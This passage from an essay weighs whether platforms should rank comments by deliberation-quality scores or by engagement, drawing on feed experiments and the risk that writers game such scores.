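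They propose that a platform should instead look for ways to contribute to the wider political system, such as drawing more people in, collecting their arguments into coherent positions, and passing these on to other citizens and to representatives. For the inspection plan, that would mean gathering Ms Farrell's account and similar ones into a single case for the committee, without having to decide whether hers was a high-quality comment. The proposal is attractive, but it replaces one measurement problem with another, because somebody has to check that the summary is fair to the tenants.

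A defender of optimising for scores can accept all these criticisms and still argue that the scores are better than what most platforms use now. Most already rank by predicted clicks, shares and viewing time, and writers have had years to learn how to get them. If engagement has no correlation with the quality of reasons, the top 1 per cent of comments by engagement are only average in quality. If gaming had weakened a deliberation score until its correlation with quality was 0.3, the top 1 per cent by that score would still be 0.8 standard deviations better than average. The experiments also suggest that platforms could make the change without losing their audience. In Stray and colleagues' study, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

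This is a good argument against the engagement feed, but Jia and colleagues' chronological feed did as well as their scored one and has no quality score to imitate. The chronological feed looks weaker on real platforms. Stray and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which it had no effect on polarization, while their own rankings had a small effect.

The argument also assumes that imitation can only weaken a score's link with quality. If the people with the worst reasons work hardest on the style, the correlation could turn negative, and the top-ranked comments would be worse than a random selection. A platform could watch for this by having people regularly rate a sample of comments without seeing the scores. The sample would have to include low-ranked comments, because the featured ones all have similar scores and would reveal little about whether higher scores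 still go with better reasons.
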